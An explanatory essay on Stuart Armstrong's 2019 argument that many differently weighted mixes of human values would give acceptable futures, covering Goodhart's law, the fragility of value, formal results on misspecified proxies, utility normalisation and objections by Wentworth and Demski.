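# Stuart Armstrong's "Very different, very adequate outcomes" and whether an imperfect goal must lead to disaster

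## Why a nearly right goal is feared to end in disaster

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better, and an agent with such a function tries to make the number as large as possible. Russell (2022), a computer scientist at Berkeley, traces this idea from the theory of rational choice in *If We Succeed*. He begins with Daniel Bernoulli, who in the eighteenth century replaced money with an inner quantity he called utility, and continues to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in the twentieth that one can treat any agent with suitably consistent preferences as maximising expected utility. Artificial intelligence researchers adopted the idea in what Russell calls the standard model, where people supply the objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it.

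Giving a machine an objective to maximise works well for a route planner or a chess program. A machine with wide influence over the world would need an objective close to human values as a whole, and nobody has written those down. Value learning is the attempt to have the machine infer them from evidence such as people's choices. Whether the machine learns its goal from data or people write it by hand, the result is a proxy, which the machine maximises in place of what people really value. On the pessimistic view, a sufficiently capable machine that maximised a nearly right goal would bring about a future with almost nothing in it worth having. This view is the background to AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong's argument that many different futures would be acceptable.

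### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to diverge from the real goal once someone optimises the proxy strongly. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The name now covers several mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four.

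- Regressional: anyone who selects for a high proxy score selects partly for merit and partly for lucky error, so the true value of the winners tends to fall short of their scores.
- Extremal: optimisation moves the world into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, much as a wind gauge misreads speeds beyond its design limits.
- Causal: the intervention itself breaks the link, as when a teacher raises the marks by altering them and nobody learns anything more.
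- Adversarial: another agent with different aims exploits the measure. In a story from colonial India, people bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

The regressional effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but mild. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, where the proxy is the goal plus random noise, a higher proxy score still means a higher true value on average. The fear of disaster comes from the other mechanisms, especially the extremal one, because a very capable machine could take the world far from the conditions in which people checked the proxy.

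A commenter on Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* (2019) gave a small example with no noise and no adversary. Someone's true utility is x + 2y. In their experience, y has always been 10 while x has varied between 1 and 4, so they have never noticed that y matters, and they maximise only x. x and y draw on the same resources, so x + y cannot exceed 20.

| x (the proxy) | y | True utility, x + 2y |
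|---|---|---|
| 2 (start) | 10 | 22 |
| 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 18 | 2 | 22 |
| 20 (proxy at its maximum) | 0 | 20 |

Up to x = 10 there are idle resources, so the proxy works well. After that, each further unit of x uses up a unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so true utility falls by one at every step. At x = 18 true utility is back at its starting level, and at x = 20 the person is worse off than if they had done nothing. The best state within the limit is the opposite extreme, with x at 0 and y at 20, and is worth 40.

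The commenter points out that small changes to the set-up change when, or whether, maximising x does harm. If the pool had been fully used at the start, the first step would have done harm, while with an unlimited pool no step would have. If y had been worth less than x, for example with a true utility of 2x + y, maximising x would have been the right policy throughout, raising utility from 14 to 40. Knowing that the proxy omits one term and that everything is linear is therefore not enough to work out when to stop.

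People use the name Goodhart's law for both a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that beyond some point, raising the proxy no longer advances the goal. The strong claim is that raising it further sets back the goal, eventually leaving it worse served than if nobody had optimised anything. Overfitting in machine learning can take the strong form. With enough training, a model's performance on new examples first improves, then levels off, and then deteriorates, while its score on the training set keeps climbing.

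Armstrong writes U for the true utility, V for the proxy and W = U − V for the gap between them. The weak claim is only that W may not be zero. If an agent knows this and considers any given W exactly as likely as −W, the possible errors cancel and it keeps maximising V. The strong claim is that the expected value of U is higher under some default policy than under the policy that maximises V.

His illustration is a nail factory whose proxy V counts straight pieces of metal, while the owner's true goal U counts nails. A powerful agent that maximises V takes over the world's metal, so V rises enormously and U collapses. Now suppose the true goal had been 2V − U. This goal differs from V by as much as U does, in the opposite direction, but maximising V would raise it greatly. The size of an error therefore doesn't determine whether it does damage. The strong claim needs a further premise about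 what people want, and Armstrong accepts one. He tells a commenter that the harmful pattern holds for the things humans typically care about, but not for utility functions in general.

### Omitted variables and fragile values

AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* quotes Russell's reason for expecting the harmful pattern. When a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. Russell compares this to the tales of the genie and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

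As in the x + 2y case, an objective that gives no credit for a variable gives the system no reason to preserve it, so the system will give up any amount of it for the slightest gain elsewhere. *Edge instantiation* gives the example of a machine that maximises the number of smiling faces. The easiest way to get more smiles is to make each one as small as possible, so the winning solution consists of the tiniest things that still count as smiles. The ambiguity of the word "smile" is only part of the problem. A random reading of it might well have been harmless, but the highest-scoring reading tends to be an extreme one.

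Russell's remark needs the word "often". According to *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, the remark is likely to be true when the objective pushes the variables it depends on to values that would never arise naturally, but less obviously true when those variables need only take plausible values.

Even where the remark holds, it does not yet amount to disaster. In the x + 2y case, the person loses all of y and still has 20 points out of a possible 40. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that human values do not add up this way, and that leaving out one of them can destroy the value of the rest. His main example is boredom. A mind with nearly all human values except the wish not to do the same thing over and over would find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind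 without the idea that feelings should be about something real would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without ever doing either. A third mind would make real discoveries but put no value on conscious experience, so nobody would be there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky is unsure whether such a mind is possible.

The earlier example shows how much the outcome depends on this. If we use the product of x and y instead of the sum x + 2y, the value along the same path rises from 20 to 100 and then falls to 0.

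Yudkowsky anticipates two objections. The first is that an intelligent machine would notice that endless repetition is pointless. He replies that it would judge by its own utility function, which doesn't penalise repetition. He argues that human boredom is an accident of evolution, and that most possible maximisers would explore only as much as was efficient and then exploit the best thing they had found. The second objection is that he is being parochial, and that a future strange to us might still be wonderful. He welcomes such futures, but claims that they come about only when something that cares about novelty, discovery and joy works to produce them, and that once the machine has discarded those values, nothing remains that would bring them back.

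Yudkowsky's case rests on thought experiments, and he says a full defence would draw on three quarters of what he had written on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. His claim is also narrower than its reputation suggests. He holds that more than one possible single blow would destroy all value, but writes that "not every single blow will shatter all value".

### Proofs that omission is costly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turned Russell's remark into a theorem. In its model, the world has L attributes, and a human's utility rises continuously with each one. Resources are limited, and increasing any attribute uses more of them. Each attribute has a minimum value. The human gives a robot a proxy for this utility that rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one. The robot then changes the world step by step, and in the long run it raises the proxy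 as high as possible.

If the process settles down, every attribute that the proxy ignores ends at its floor, because otherwise the robot could convert a little of what remained into an attribute that the proxy includes. The main theorem is that for any level of utility, however low, a deep enough floor on an ignored attribute guarantees that optimisation will eventually take the human below that level. This is true whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever algorithm the robot uses. The guarantee holds exactly when, for every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell loosely paraphrase this condition to mean that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

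The x + 2y case fails that condition. A person who had mistakenly maximised y and ignored x would have done well, because true utility along the resource limit is 20 + y, which keeps rising with y. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that their condition holds if utility and resource costs are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, if every attribute's marginal cost stays above some fixed positive amount, and if returns diminish, so that the utility gained from an extra unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows. The gains from increasing the favoured attributes then shrink, while the losses from reducing the neglected ones do not.

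Their example is a system that ranks posts for users. True utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four may not total more than 100. When the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, true utility rises at first, levels off and then drops below its starting point. The same happens for every other pair of attributes. If no attribute can go below zero, the best possible total is 20, with 5 of each, and a system that maximises only two attributes ends at about 14, which is a loss but hardly a catastrophe. The unbounded harm in the theorem comes from letting attributes fall far below zero, so it applies to values whose absence is terrible and not merely disappointing. The harm also depends on the robot pursuing a fixed proxy without further intervention. In the same model, the human gains if the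 robot holds the ignored attributes constant, and regularly revising the proxy can also help.

A newer result does not use attributes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy defined over outcomes. They compare it with two baselines, each representing a different kind of ignorance. In the first, a robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. In the second, a superintelligent robot maximises a randomly chosen objective and rearranges the world into something unrecognisable. They define catastrophe as performance below a threshold between these two baselines.

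Marklund and colleagues then prove a lower bound on how much information about the true objective the proxy must carry if the agent is to stay above the threshold. The bound is the product of two factors. The first grows with how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome at all. The second is 1/p, where p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. This factor reflects the need for fallback options in case a given safe outcome is unreachable. If the threshold is 0.5 and the score for pursuing an unrelated goal, with a margin for its spread, is 0.01, the first factor is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a billion, the designer must then convey at least 2.3 billion bits. They expect realistic figures to be far larger, and prohibitive.

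The result depends heavily on the assumption that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Under this assumption, learning that one future is good tells the agent nothing about a future almost identical to it. A second version of the theorem allows clusters of outcomes that share a value, but the clusters are still independent of one another. This comes close to assuming that value is fragile, so anyone who thinks that good futures lie near other good futures can accept the proof but doubt that it applies. The more hopeful half of the paper shows that, under a mild condition, some proxy that carries very little information will still beat doing nothing if the agent optimises it gently enough.

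### The view today

The best-known current statement of this fear is the book by Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares is president of the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, and both hold that, by default, people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it. Their online supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, discusses the nearly right goal and returns to the example of a mind without a taste for novelty. They do not expect that outcome, because engineers skilled enough to instil every value but one could almost surely keep the machine from acting until they had finished. They expect present training methods to miss the intended goal by much more.

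They also reject a more modest hope, that a machine with a billion preferences might have "free people getting what they want" as one of them and spend a billionth of the universe on it. They argue that the other preferences would distort this one, and that it could be interpreted in many ways. The machine might grant every wish without safeguards, including someone's wish for humanity to end. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes. They argue that people will flourish only if flourishing people are part of the outcome the machine most prefers among those it can achieve, which is a narrow target. They describe these cases as illustrations, and the cases show that caring can go wrong in many ways, but not how often it would.

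Yudkowsky and Soares draw a distinction in the supplement that bears directly on Armstrong's argument. Loading some human values into a machine, they write, is different from loading all of them with a low weight, in which case they would become prominent once the machine's other values were saturated. They are arguing against the first idea. They add in a footnote that the values need not be perfect, and that in principle a machine could aim at whatever people are trying to do without anyone listing and weighting each desire.

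Some errors in a machine's goal are survivable. *On the fragility of values* considers a machine with the correct utility function U plus an irrelevant extra term W. If W can only vary between 0 and 1, the machine will never give up more than one unit of U to increase W, so the world it runs will be good if one unit of U is a small loss. On this account, values are fragile while people are trying to define them but fairly robust once defined.

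A goal that includes everything people care about, but in the wrong proportions, falls between one that omits a value and one that adds a harmless extra. In the first example, a proxy of 2x + y includes both values but swaps their weights. Its maximum is at x = 20 and y = 0, the same point the person reached by forgetting y. But in that example, additional x or y never becomes less valuable, however much there already is. The example therefore leaves open whether wrong weights are as disastrous as an omission when values level off, as human values tend to, or whether errors of any kind are disastrous only in special cases.

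## Armstrong's argument that many different futures would be acceptable

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, discussed the problem of wrong weights in a short post of 2 August 2019. He imagined a machine whose goal included two things that people value, and considered how much harm would result if nobody knew the right balance between them.

### A mix of preference and pleasure

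Up is a utility function that somehow expresses a person's preferences, and Uh is one that measures their pleasure. The machine maximises

U(q) = q·Up + (1 − q)·Uh

where q is the weight on preferences and lies between 0 and 1. Armstrong describes what he expects in the middle of this range and at its edges.

| q | Expected outcome | Armstrong's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | People are happy, but their preferences count for nothing | Clear disaster |
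| 5% | People are generally happy, and get what they want unless it would make them unhappy | Acceptable |
| 95% | People get what they want unless it would make them hugely miserable | Acceptable |
| Near 1 | People get what they want, but might always be miserable | Possible disaster |

Over the whole future of the universe, a q of 5% and a q of 95% could lead to very different futures. Armstrong's central claim is that no value in this range would be really bad, because none of these futures resembles the disasters that could follow if a machine maximised a random utility function. People would have preferences about the value of q, but he thinks few would risk the survival of the universe to change it.

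The two edges differ because preferences usually include a preference for pleasure, while pleasure doesn't include getting what one wants. Suppose pleasure makes up 30% of Up and the person's other wishes, R, make up 70%. Then U(q) equals (1 − 0.7q)·Uh + 0.7q·R. At q = 1 pleasure still has a weight of 30%, but at q = 0 the other wishes have no weight. Armstrong says this overlap is all that protects people at the upper edge, and that it might not hold in all circumstances.

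Two commenters questioned this part of his argument. Veedrac asked how a future in which everyone's preferences are satisfied could be a disaster, and Donald Hobson asked why pleasure needs a term of its own. An answer can be drawn from a footnote to the post. Armstrong calls Up a somewhat naive form of preference utilitarianism, on which whatever a person chooses is fine, and points out that someone can be miserable and still unwilling to choose otherwise, as in some forms of depression. He gave a starker example the following month in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). In it, someone breeds a race of people who very much want to be slaves but don't particularly enjoy it. Their slavery would score well if only preferences counted, but with a separate term for pleasure, their lack of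 enjoyment counts against it.

In a second footnote, Armstrong limits the argument to cases with a trade-off between Up and Uh. If people could take a pill that made them happy and still pursue everything they wanted, the machine could maximise both. Every q strictly between 0 and 1 would then have the same best outcome, rather than "very different" ones.

Armstrong doesn't mention Goodhart's law in the post, but a reader can connect the two. At q = 0 the goal omits preferences, which is Russell's case of the missing variable. Anywhere in the middle, it includes both values and at worst gets their proportions wrong. Armstrong is in effect claiming that leaving out a value is disastrous but getting the proportions wrong is not. He bases this on his own judgement of the outcomes, not on a calculation. Whether a maximiser would produce such mixed futures depends on the shape of the trade-off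 between the two values.

### Putting values on a common scale

The researcher John Wentworth objected that the weights are meaningless until the scales of the utility functions are fixed. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number doesn't change which choices maximise it. But if Up's values were a thousand times larger, a q of 5% would have the same effect as a q of about 98% on the old scale, and all values from 5% to 95% would lie close to the upper edge. Armstrong's safe middle range therefore exists only after normalisation, which puts different utility functions on a common scale.

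Wentworth also pointed out that the possibility of severe pain could compress the scale for pleasure. How much it does so depends on the method of normalisation. Suppose a person's pleasure ranges from −10 to 10 across the policies open to a machine, with an average of 0, and a certain improvement is worth 5. Then suppose that one policy in a thousand is added that leads to agony at −10,000.

| Method | Value of the improvement before | Value after adding the agony |
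|---|---|---|
| Min-max (worst policy 0, best policy 1) | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
| Mean-max (average policy 0, best policy 1) | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Under min-max, the mere possibility of agony all but removes ordinary pleasures from the calculation. Under mean-max, it halves their weight.

Armstrong answered Wentworth that a normalisation need only give results that aren't crazy. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes his attempt with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill to find a principled method for someone torn between moral theories. Without a common scale, a theory that adds up everyone's welfare would outweigh one that averages it, simply because its numbers grow with the population. They compared five methods and found none that was better in every way, which gave Armstrong reason not to ask for more. Min-max, which he calls the dumbest, had the best formal properties. For example,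 it gives the same answer if someone lists an option twice, and mean-max does not. He still preferred mean-max because it uses the gap between a random policy and the best one, which is the gap an agent with a single goal tries to close.

By September 2019 Armstrong was looking for a replacement for mean-max. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* lists several faults of the method, among them that a "random policy" is hard to define and includes options that aren't sensible under any theory. The post proposes a different baseline, the random dictator, which picks one of the competing utility functions at random and maximises it. Each function's scale is then the difference between its highest achievable value and its expected value under the random dictator.

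Armstrong noticed that this favours whichever function is already ahead. If two goals conflict completely and have weights of 90% and 10%, the lottery already gives the first goal 90% of what it could have, so its gap is only 0.1, while the other goal's gap is 0.9. Dividing by these gaps and then applying the weights turns a ratio of 9 to 1 into 81 to 1. A mix that looked like q = 90% would behave like one of almost 99%. Armstrong wasn't sure how serious this problem was, but it does matter for his argument about q, because a method with attractive properties can move a mix from the middle of the range to the edge without anyone intending it.

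Specialists have not settled the question. A later journal article, *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argues for giving every utility function the same variance. Armstrong had considered it a big worry that this method's results can change because of details that are irrelevant under every theory, such as the colour of ink in a proposal. His reply to Wentworth requires some way of recognising a crazy result, but not agreement among the specialists.

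### Why the research agenda needs the idea

Armstrong wrote the post to explain what he had meant by "adequate" outcomes in a research agenda published that June. The agenda is a plan for preference synthesis, which means combining a person's many partial and conflicting preferences into one utility function. This requires a long series of design choices, many of them arbitrary, and the plan works only if most of these choices don't matter much.

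Armstrong had argued in *why we need a theory of human values* that the usual ways of inferring people's values are not enough on their own. These methods look at what people choose, what they say they want, what they regret, or what they would conclude after idealised reflection. In everyday life the methods roughly agree. Armstrong compares them to weather measurements in a town that has only bright sunny days and snowstorms, where air pressure, wind speed, cloud cover or temperature is each enough to identify the weather. In more varied weather, the measurements no longer agree. Similarly, a powerful machine would put people in unfamiliar situations where the methods for inferring values disagree. The methods also fail in ordinary cases. In 1919 some of the Chicago White Sox were trying to lose, so anyone who inferred their goals from baseball's usual aim would have been wrong. People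 can patch each failure they notice, but there will be others they haven't thought of.

The agenda therefore starts with partial preferences, which are comparisons that a person makes in a small mental model where one thing varies and everything else stays the same. For example, a person might compare being rich with being poor, or going to the cinema with a friend with going alone, and prefer the first. Each partial preference has a weight that reflects how strongly the person feels. The procedure groups similar preferences, extends each group to cover all possible worlds, puts the groups on a common scale, and adds them up according to their weights. Meta-preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern.

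Armstrong expects most contradictions between preferences to resolve when the preferences are added together, because two preferences are rarely exact opposites. For example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play aggressive online games. For preferences about what kind of person to be, which seem more fragile, he suggests a smooth minimum instead of a sum. A smooth minimum gives the most influence to the least satisfied preference without ignoring the rest.

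*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The robot has mild, inconsistent preferences about where each object should go, and the synthesis turns these into sensible rewards for using the right bin. But because the robot has no preference between a blue egg on the conveyor belt and one anywhere else, the procedure gives both categories the same average value by default. Some positions on the belt therefore receive a positive reward, which makes no sense given that the robot dislikes objects moving along it. A meta-preference that only the bins should matter then removes this error by deleting all the belt values. However, Armstrong supplied both the default and the meta-preference himself, and he assumed that machine learning would correctly separate noise from real differences.

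Armstrong writes that the agenda leaves many degrees of freedom, and hopes that each way of settling them will produce a utility function that avoids disaster. In the Future of Life Institute interview he treats this as a test of the approach, saying that something has gone wrong if a slight change to the synthesis would lead to disaster. His example mixes total utilitarianism, which adds up welfare, with average utilitarianism. Splits of 45/55, 50/50 and 55/45 would produce very different futures, and an agent maximising any one of these mixes would consider the other two futures very bad. People, who are seldom split exactly 50/50 themselves, should find all three about equally good. Armstrong then corrects himself, because none of the three would be acceptable if it left out everything else people care about. He claims that the exact weights stop mattering once all the preferences are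 included.

### Keeping clear of disaster

In a forerunner of the agenda from March 2019, Armstrong had listed three parts of a theory of human values: a definition of basic preferences, a method for combining them, and a guarantee, rather than just a hope, that noise or different choices in the first two parts would not lead to a terrible outcome. He admitted that the guarantee was the hardest part because "terrible" had no definition, and a full definition could itself serve as the utility function.

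Armstrong gave reasons for optimism. An outcome can be terrible because people lose something precious for good, or because it falls far short of the best possible. He thought actual people care far more about the loss, though a strict maximiser may regard the two as equally bad, so the design only has to prevent the loss. The future also contains vast resources, and most values show diminishing returns, so at some point it becomes easier to do a little for a minor preference than to do still more for a major one. He expected different starting points to lead to different but acceptable futures. The remaining danger was leaving something out, and he wrote that his greatest fear was ending up with a series of patches that stopped only when he could think of no more.

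The synthesis in the June agenda includes some protection against disaster. If preferences about pain, autonomy and personal growth happened to combine in a way that favoured killing everyone, a strong preference against killing everyone would counteract this. In the interview, Armstrong says the most obvious route to disaster is giving some preferences excessive priority over others, which is the danger at extreme values of q. The agenda also gives less weight to preferences about situations so strange that familiar concepts break down, and he suggests a slight penalty for entering them. The world could still be transformed, since he would count *Star Trek* as familiar because its characters face choices that present-day viewers understand.

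Armstrong notes that if the synthesis faithfully combines a person's preferences, it is unclear by what standard anyone could call the result a disaster. He answers that some concerns, such as the fear of a world that looks wonderful but is not, are about the process as a whole and don't fit the format of a partial preference. He would have designers keep a short list of criteria for these concerns and check the finished utility function against it.

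A real machine would have to work with a rough approximation of the ideal synthesis, and Armstrong expects the two to differ in many ways. He argues that the machine could still avoid terrible outcomes, such as ending all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful. People can easily see that they don't want this, so a very intelligent machine could see it too and would avoid it. He advises caution with arguments of this type, but finds it hard to think of a failure that people would recognise and a smart machine would not.

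One commenter on the agenda objected that the AI's intelligence can't guarantee a good synthesis if designers build the synthesis separately and feed its result into the AI. A machine could understand that people hate loneliness and still maximise a faulty function it was given. Armstrong explained that he was assuming a sound definition of the ideal synthesis, which the machine would then approximate. The commenter accepted that version but asked how to make a machine aim at the ideal, and why anyone should trust the ideal to capture what people care about. Armstrong replied that designers would give the machine the definition, a way to connect its terms to the world, and a list of valid approximations. He cited the rest of the agenda as the case that the ideal is right, and agreed that both points need more research. The argument from intelligence therefore helps with errors in approximating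 the ideal, but only after someone has worked out how to specify it.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic critique, places the difficulty even earlier. It describes the agenda as mainly a list of hand-designed parts, and suggests that much of the real work may be hidden in extracting partial preferences and reasoning about meta-preferences. People often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine acted on them. Such errors corrupt the inputs being weighted, so tolerance for different weights doesn't protect against them. The critique draws on image recognition, where large models with few hand-designed features beat careful human engineering. In the interview, Armstrong answers that researchers in that field can check their results against the right answer. Nobody has a right answer for human values, so he adds constraints by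 hand to rule out disasters that more data would not. He put the chance of the whole approach leading to safe AI at a little over 10%, and the chance of some of its ideas helping other approaches at 95%.

In a short passage on uncertainty in the agenda, Armstrong refers to arguments that maximising an approximation to the ideal synthesis causes no Goodhart-style problems, provided the machine properly accounts for what it doesn't know. He adds that others dispute this and that the debate continues.

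## When maximising an imperfect mix of values is safe

A simple calculation, which is not Armstrong's own, shows how a maximiser would treat preferences and pleasure if preferences had a weight of only 5%. Suppose a machine has a fixed stock of resources, and spends a share x on satisfying people's preferences and the remaining 1 − x on their pleasure. Each value runs from 0, when it gets no resources, to 1, when it gets all of them, and both follow the same curve f. The machine maximises

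q·f(x) + (1 − q)·f(1 − x)

and the weight on preferences, q, is 5%.

| Returns, f(x) | Resources spent on preferences | Preferences, as a share of their maximum | Pleasure, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: x | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Square root: √x | 0.3% | 5% | 99.9% |
| Logarithmic: log(1 + 1,000,000x), scaled to 1 | 5% | 78% | 99.6% |

With linear returns, a unit of resources always adds 19 times as much to the total when spent on pleasure as on preferences, so the machine spends nothing on preferences. It also spends nothing on preferences at any other q below 50%, and nothing on pleasure at any q above 50%. Armstrong's supposedly safe middle range therefore consists almost entirely of the two extremes he wanted to avoid.

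With square-root returns, preferences reach only about a twentieth of their maximum. Armstrong's claim holds comfortably with logarithmic returns. That curve is far steeper at the start, so a thousandth of the resources is enough to reach half the maximum. A 5% weight then gives preferences 5% of the resources, which takes them to 78% of their maximum and barely reduces pleasure.

The claim requires returns to diminish so sharply that a small share of the resources achieves most of what is possible. With a weaker curve such as log(1 + 100x), preferences reach only 35% of their maximum, and with log(1 + 10x) they get nothing. Armstrong expected the returns on human values to diminish sharply enough, but this is an assumption, and it could be true of only some values.

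### Values that nobody has identified

In the calculation, the machine knows which two values matter. Armstrong considered a harder case in 2018, in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*. An agent faces 1,005 variables that all start at zero. It knows that people care about five specific variables and about 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. It has a budget of 1,000, and each variable rises to the square root of the amount invested in it.

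Armstrong compares three goals for this agent. If all the variables are equally easy to raise, the results work out as follows.

| What the agent maximises | Each of the 5 known variables | Each of the other 1,000 | Average of the 105 that matter | Lowest of the 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the known 5 | 14.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Expected mean of the 105 | 8.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Expected minimum of the 105 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

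The first goal gives the usual Goodhart result, in which the agent puts all its resources into the variables it can name. The second already does much better because the agent takes into account that other variables matter too, although it knows no more about which ones they are.

Armstrong then makes some of the 1,000 variables "stiff", meaning much harder to raise. An agent maximising the expected mean leaves these barely above zero, which he finds unsatisfactory because people probably care about some of them. An agent maximising the expected minimum neglects them only when there are so few that people may not care about any. Once there are 40, the chance that people care about at least one is over 98%, and the agent raises them all.

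The minimum is an extreme version of Yudkowsky's premise that losing one value can ruin the rest. In Armstrong's model, writing this premise into the goal makes the maximiser cautious. It also lowers the five known variables from 14 to 1, and Armstrong suggests a softened minimum for cases where such a loss would be excessive.

Armstrong points out that his model is simplified, because the agent has a complete list of candidates and more of a variable is never bad. He also told a commenter that the model doesn't deal with hostile agents who exploit the measure, or with values that change over time. Another commenter doubted that any agent could do the necessary computation with as many variables as the real world contains.

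Armstrong went further in April 2019, in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*. In his example, a robot has to cross a grid to reach a flag, and its designers penalise it for running over a baby. It steers around the baby and crushes the vases. Armstrong proposes presenting the baby as one example of the things people value. The robot then estimates that about one unknown object in six matters, and takes a longer route that crushes only two objects.

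The designers may also be overconfident. Suppose they first say that one object in twelve matters, then correct this to one in nine and later one in six, when the truth is one in three. The robot can notice that the corrections all go upward and raise its estimate directly to one in three. Armstrong concluded that if the AI properly accounts for all our uncertainty, "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all." He admitted that some human uncertainty might not fit into any model the AI has.

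### When one goal takes everything

It is sometimes right to ignore a possible goal altogether. Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* (December 2019) describes a robot on a row of three squares. One possible reward function gives it 1 for each turn on the left square, and the other gives it 1 for each turn on the right square. The robot assigns them probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9% respectively and cannot learn more, so its best policy is to go left and stay there forever.

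A robot that shuttles between the two ends wastes turns on the middle square. Someone who cared only about the right square, and didn't yet know which side would come out ahead, would prefer an even chance of getting everything, even though it seems wrong for a difference of 0.2 percentage points to decide everything. Armstrong infers that people who fear this kind of behaviour are relying on something they know about their values that the example leaves out.

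Diminishing returns can make it safe to maximise an imperfect mix of values. If each further turn on a square earns slightly less than the last, and the robot discounts the future, it keeps returning to both squares forever, whatever the two probabilities. Armstrong's everyday example is that a universe with twice as much friendship but no fun is worse than one with both.

Safety also depends on whether a compromise between the goals is possible. Armstrong adds squares that give a reward under both reward functions, and the expected rewards per turn can be calculated from his numbers.

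| Square | Reward if "left" is correct | Reward if "right" is correct | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0.501 |
| Compromise | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.600 |
| Antagonistic | 1.5 | −0.1 | 0.702 |

When the compromise square is available, the robot goes there and partly satisfies both goals. In a separate version with the antagonistic square, the robot goes there and harms the less likely goal.

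Armstrong generalises this with the Pareto boundary, the set of outcomes in which no value can be served better without serving another worse. If the boundary bulges outwards, intermediate weights lead to mixed outcomes, and a small error in the weights makes a small difference. If it is flat, a small error can move the outcome from one end to the other. He expects flat boundaries mostly where goals are opposed, as when one goal is to keep people happy and the other is only to reduce suffering. When goals only compete for resources, compromise can still advance both, as it does for people's goals in most of the economy.

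A rounded boundary protects against small errors in the weights, but Armstrong's claim about q also covers large ones. With square-root returns in the calculation above, the boundary is a quarter circle, but a 5% weight on preferences gives them only 5% of their maximum. With the logarithmic curve, the boundary comes close to the point where both values are at their maximum, so even a badly wrong weight does little damage.

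The December post ends with four conditions under which people "shouldn't unduly fear Goodhart effects":

1. The AI maximises the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by probability, instead of picking the likeliest one.
2. An ideal reward function is among the candidates, and the learning process doesn't give it an unduly low probability.
3. The candidates are on a common scale, so that the AI doesn't favour whichever is easiest to satisfy.
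4. If the ideal values have diminishing returns, the learning process includes this explicitly.

Armstrong thinks the second condition is the hardest to ensure. Learning methods usually favour simple hypotheses and human values are complicated, so the correct hypothesis starts with a lower probability than simpler ones. The researcher Rohin Shah added that the post considers an AI that can't learn more about the true reward. If an AI can learn more, he said, doing so is almost always better than acting on the current average, and Armstrong agreed.

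*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on these conditions. It studies proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but may trade them off at the wrong rates. It sets a level of human value below which an outcome counts as a catastrophe, and proves that some proxy of this kind leads to catastrophe exactly when some point on the Pareto boundary lies at or below that level. In the paper's example, a restaurant's purchasing agent has a score that always rises with the number of meals and with customer satisfaction. The agent can still end up serving as many meals as possible with no customer satisfaction, even though the boundary is rounded.

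The result shows that including everything we value doesn't by itself make a goal safe. It doesn't refute Armstrong, because the catastrophic proxy can be any that rises with each attribute, including one with extreme weights or the wrong returns. The future of pure pleasure lies on the boundary in all three versions of the calculation above, so a catastrophic proxy exists in each. With logarithmic returns, however, a mix with the right curve and a q of 5% is not catastrophic. Cross and colleagues prove only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

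### Demski's objection

Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had answered Armstrong's April post with *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* in June 2019. He asked why it would be safe to optimise an average of several somewhat wrong goals if optimising one of them is dangerous, since the average is also a somewhat wrong goal. The average may be closer to the truth and so withstand more optimisation, but Demski saw no reason to think it would withstand unlimited optimisation.

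The usual defence is that maximising expected value is the best anyone can do under uncertainty. Demski replied that this holds if the probabilities are right, or at least if the correct hypothesis is among those the learner considers, an assumption called realizability. He doubted realizability because the world is far more complicated than any model inside it, and because people may not have a true utility function for the AI to find. Without realizability, a learner's beliefs may never settle, and it may keep making the same error. For example, options that it rates above 0.99 might turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, and Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee that it would detect this.

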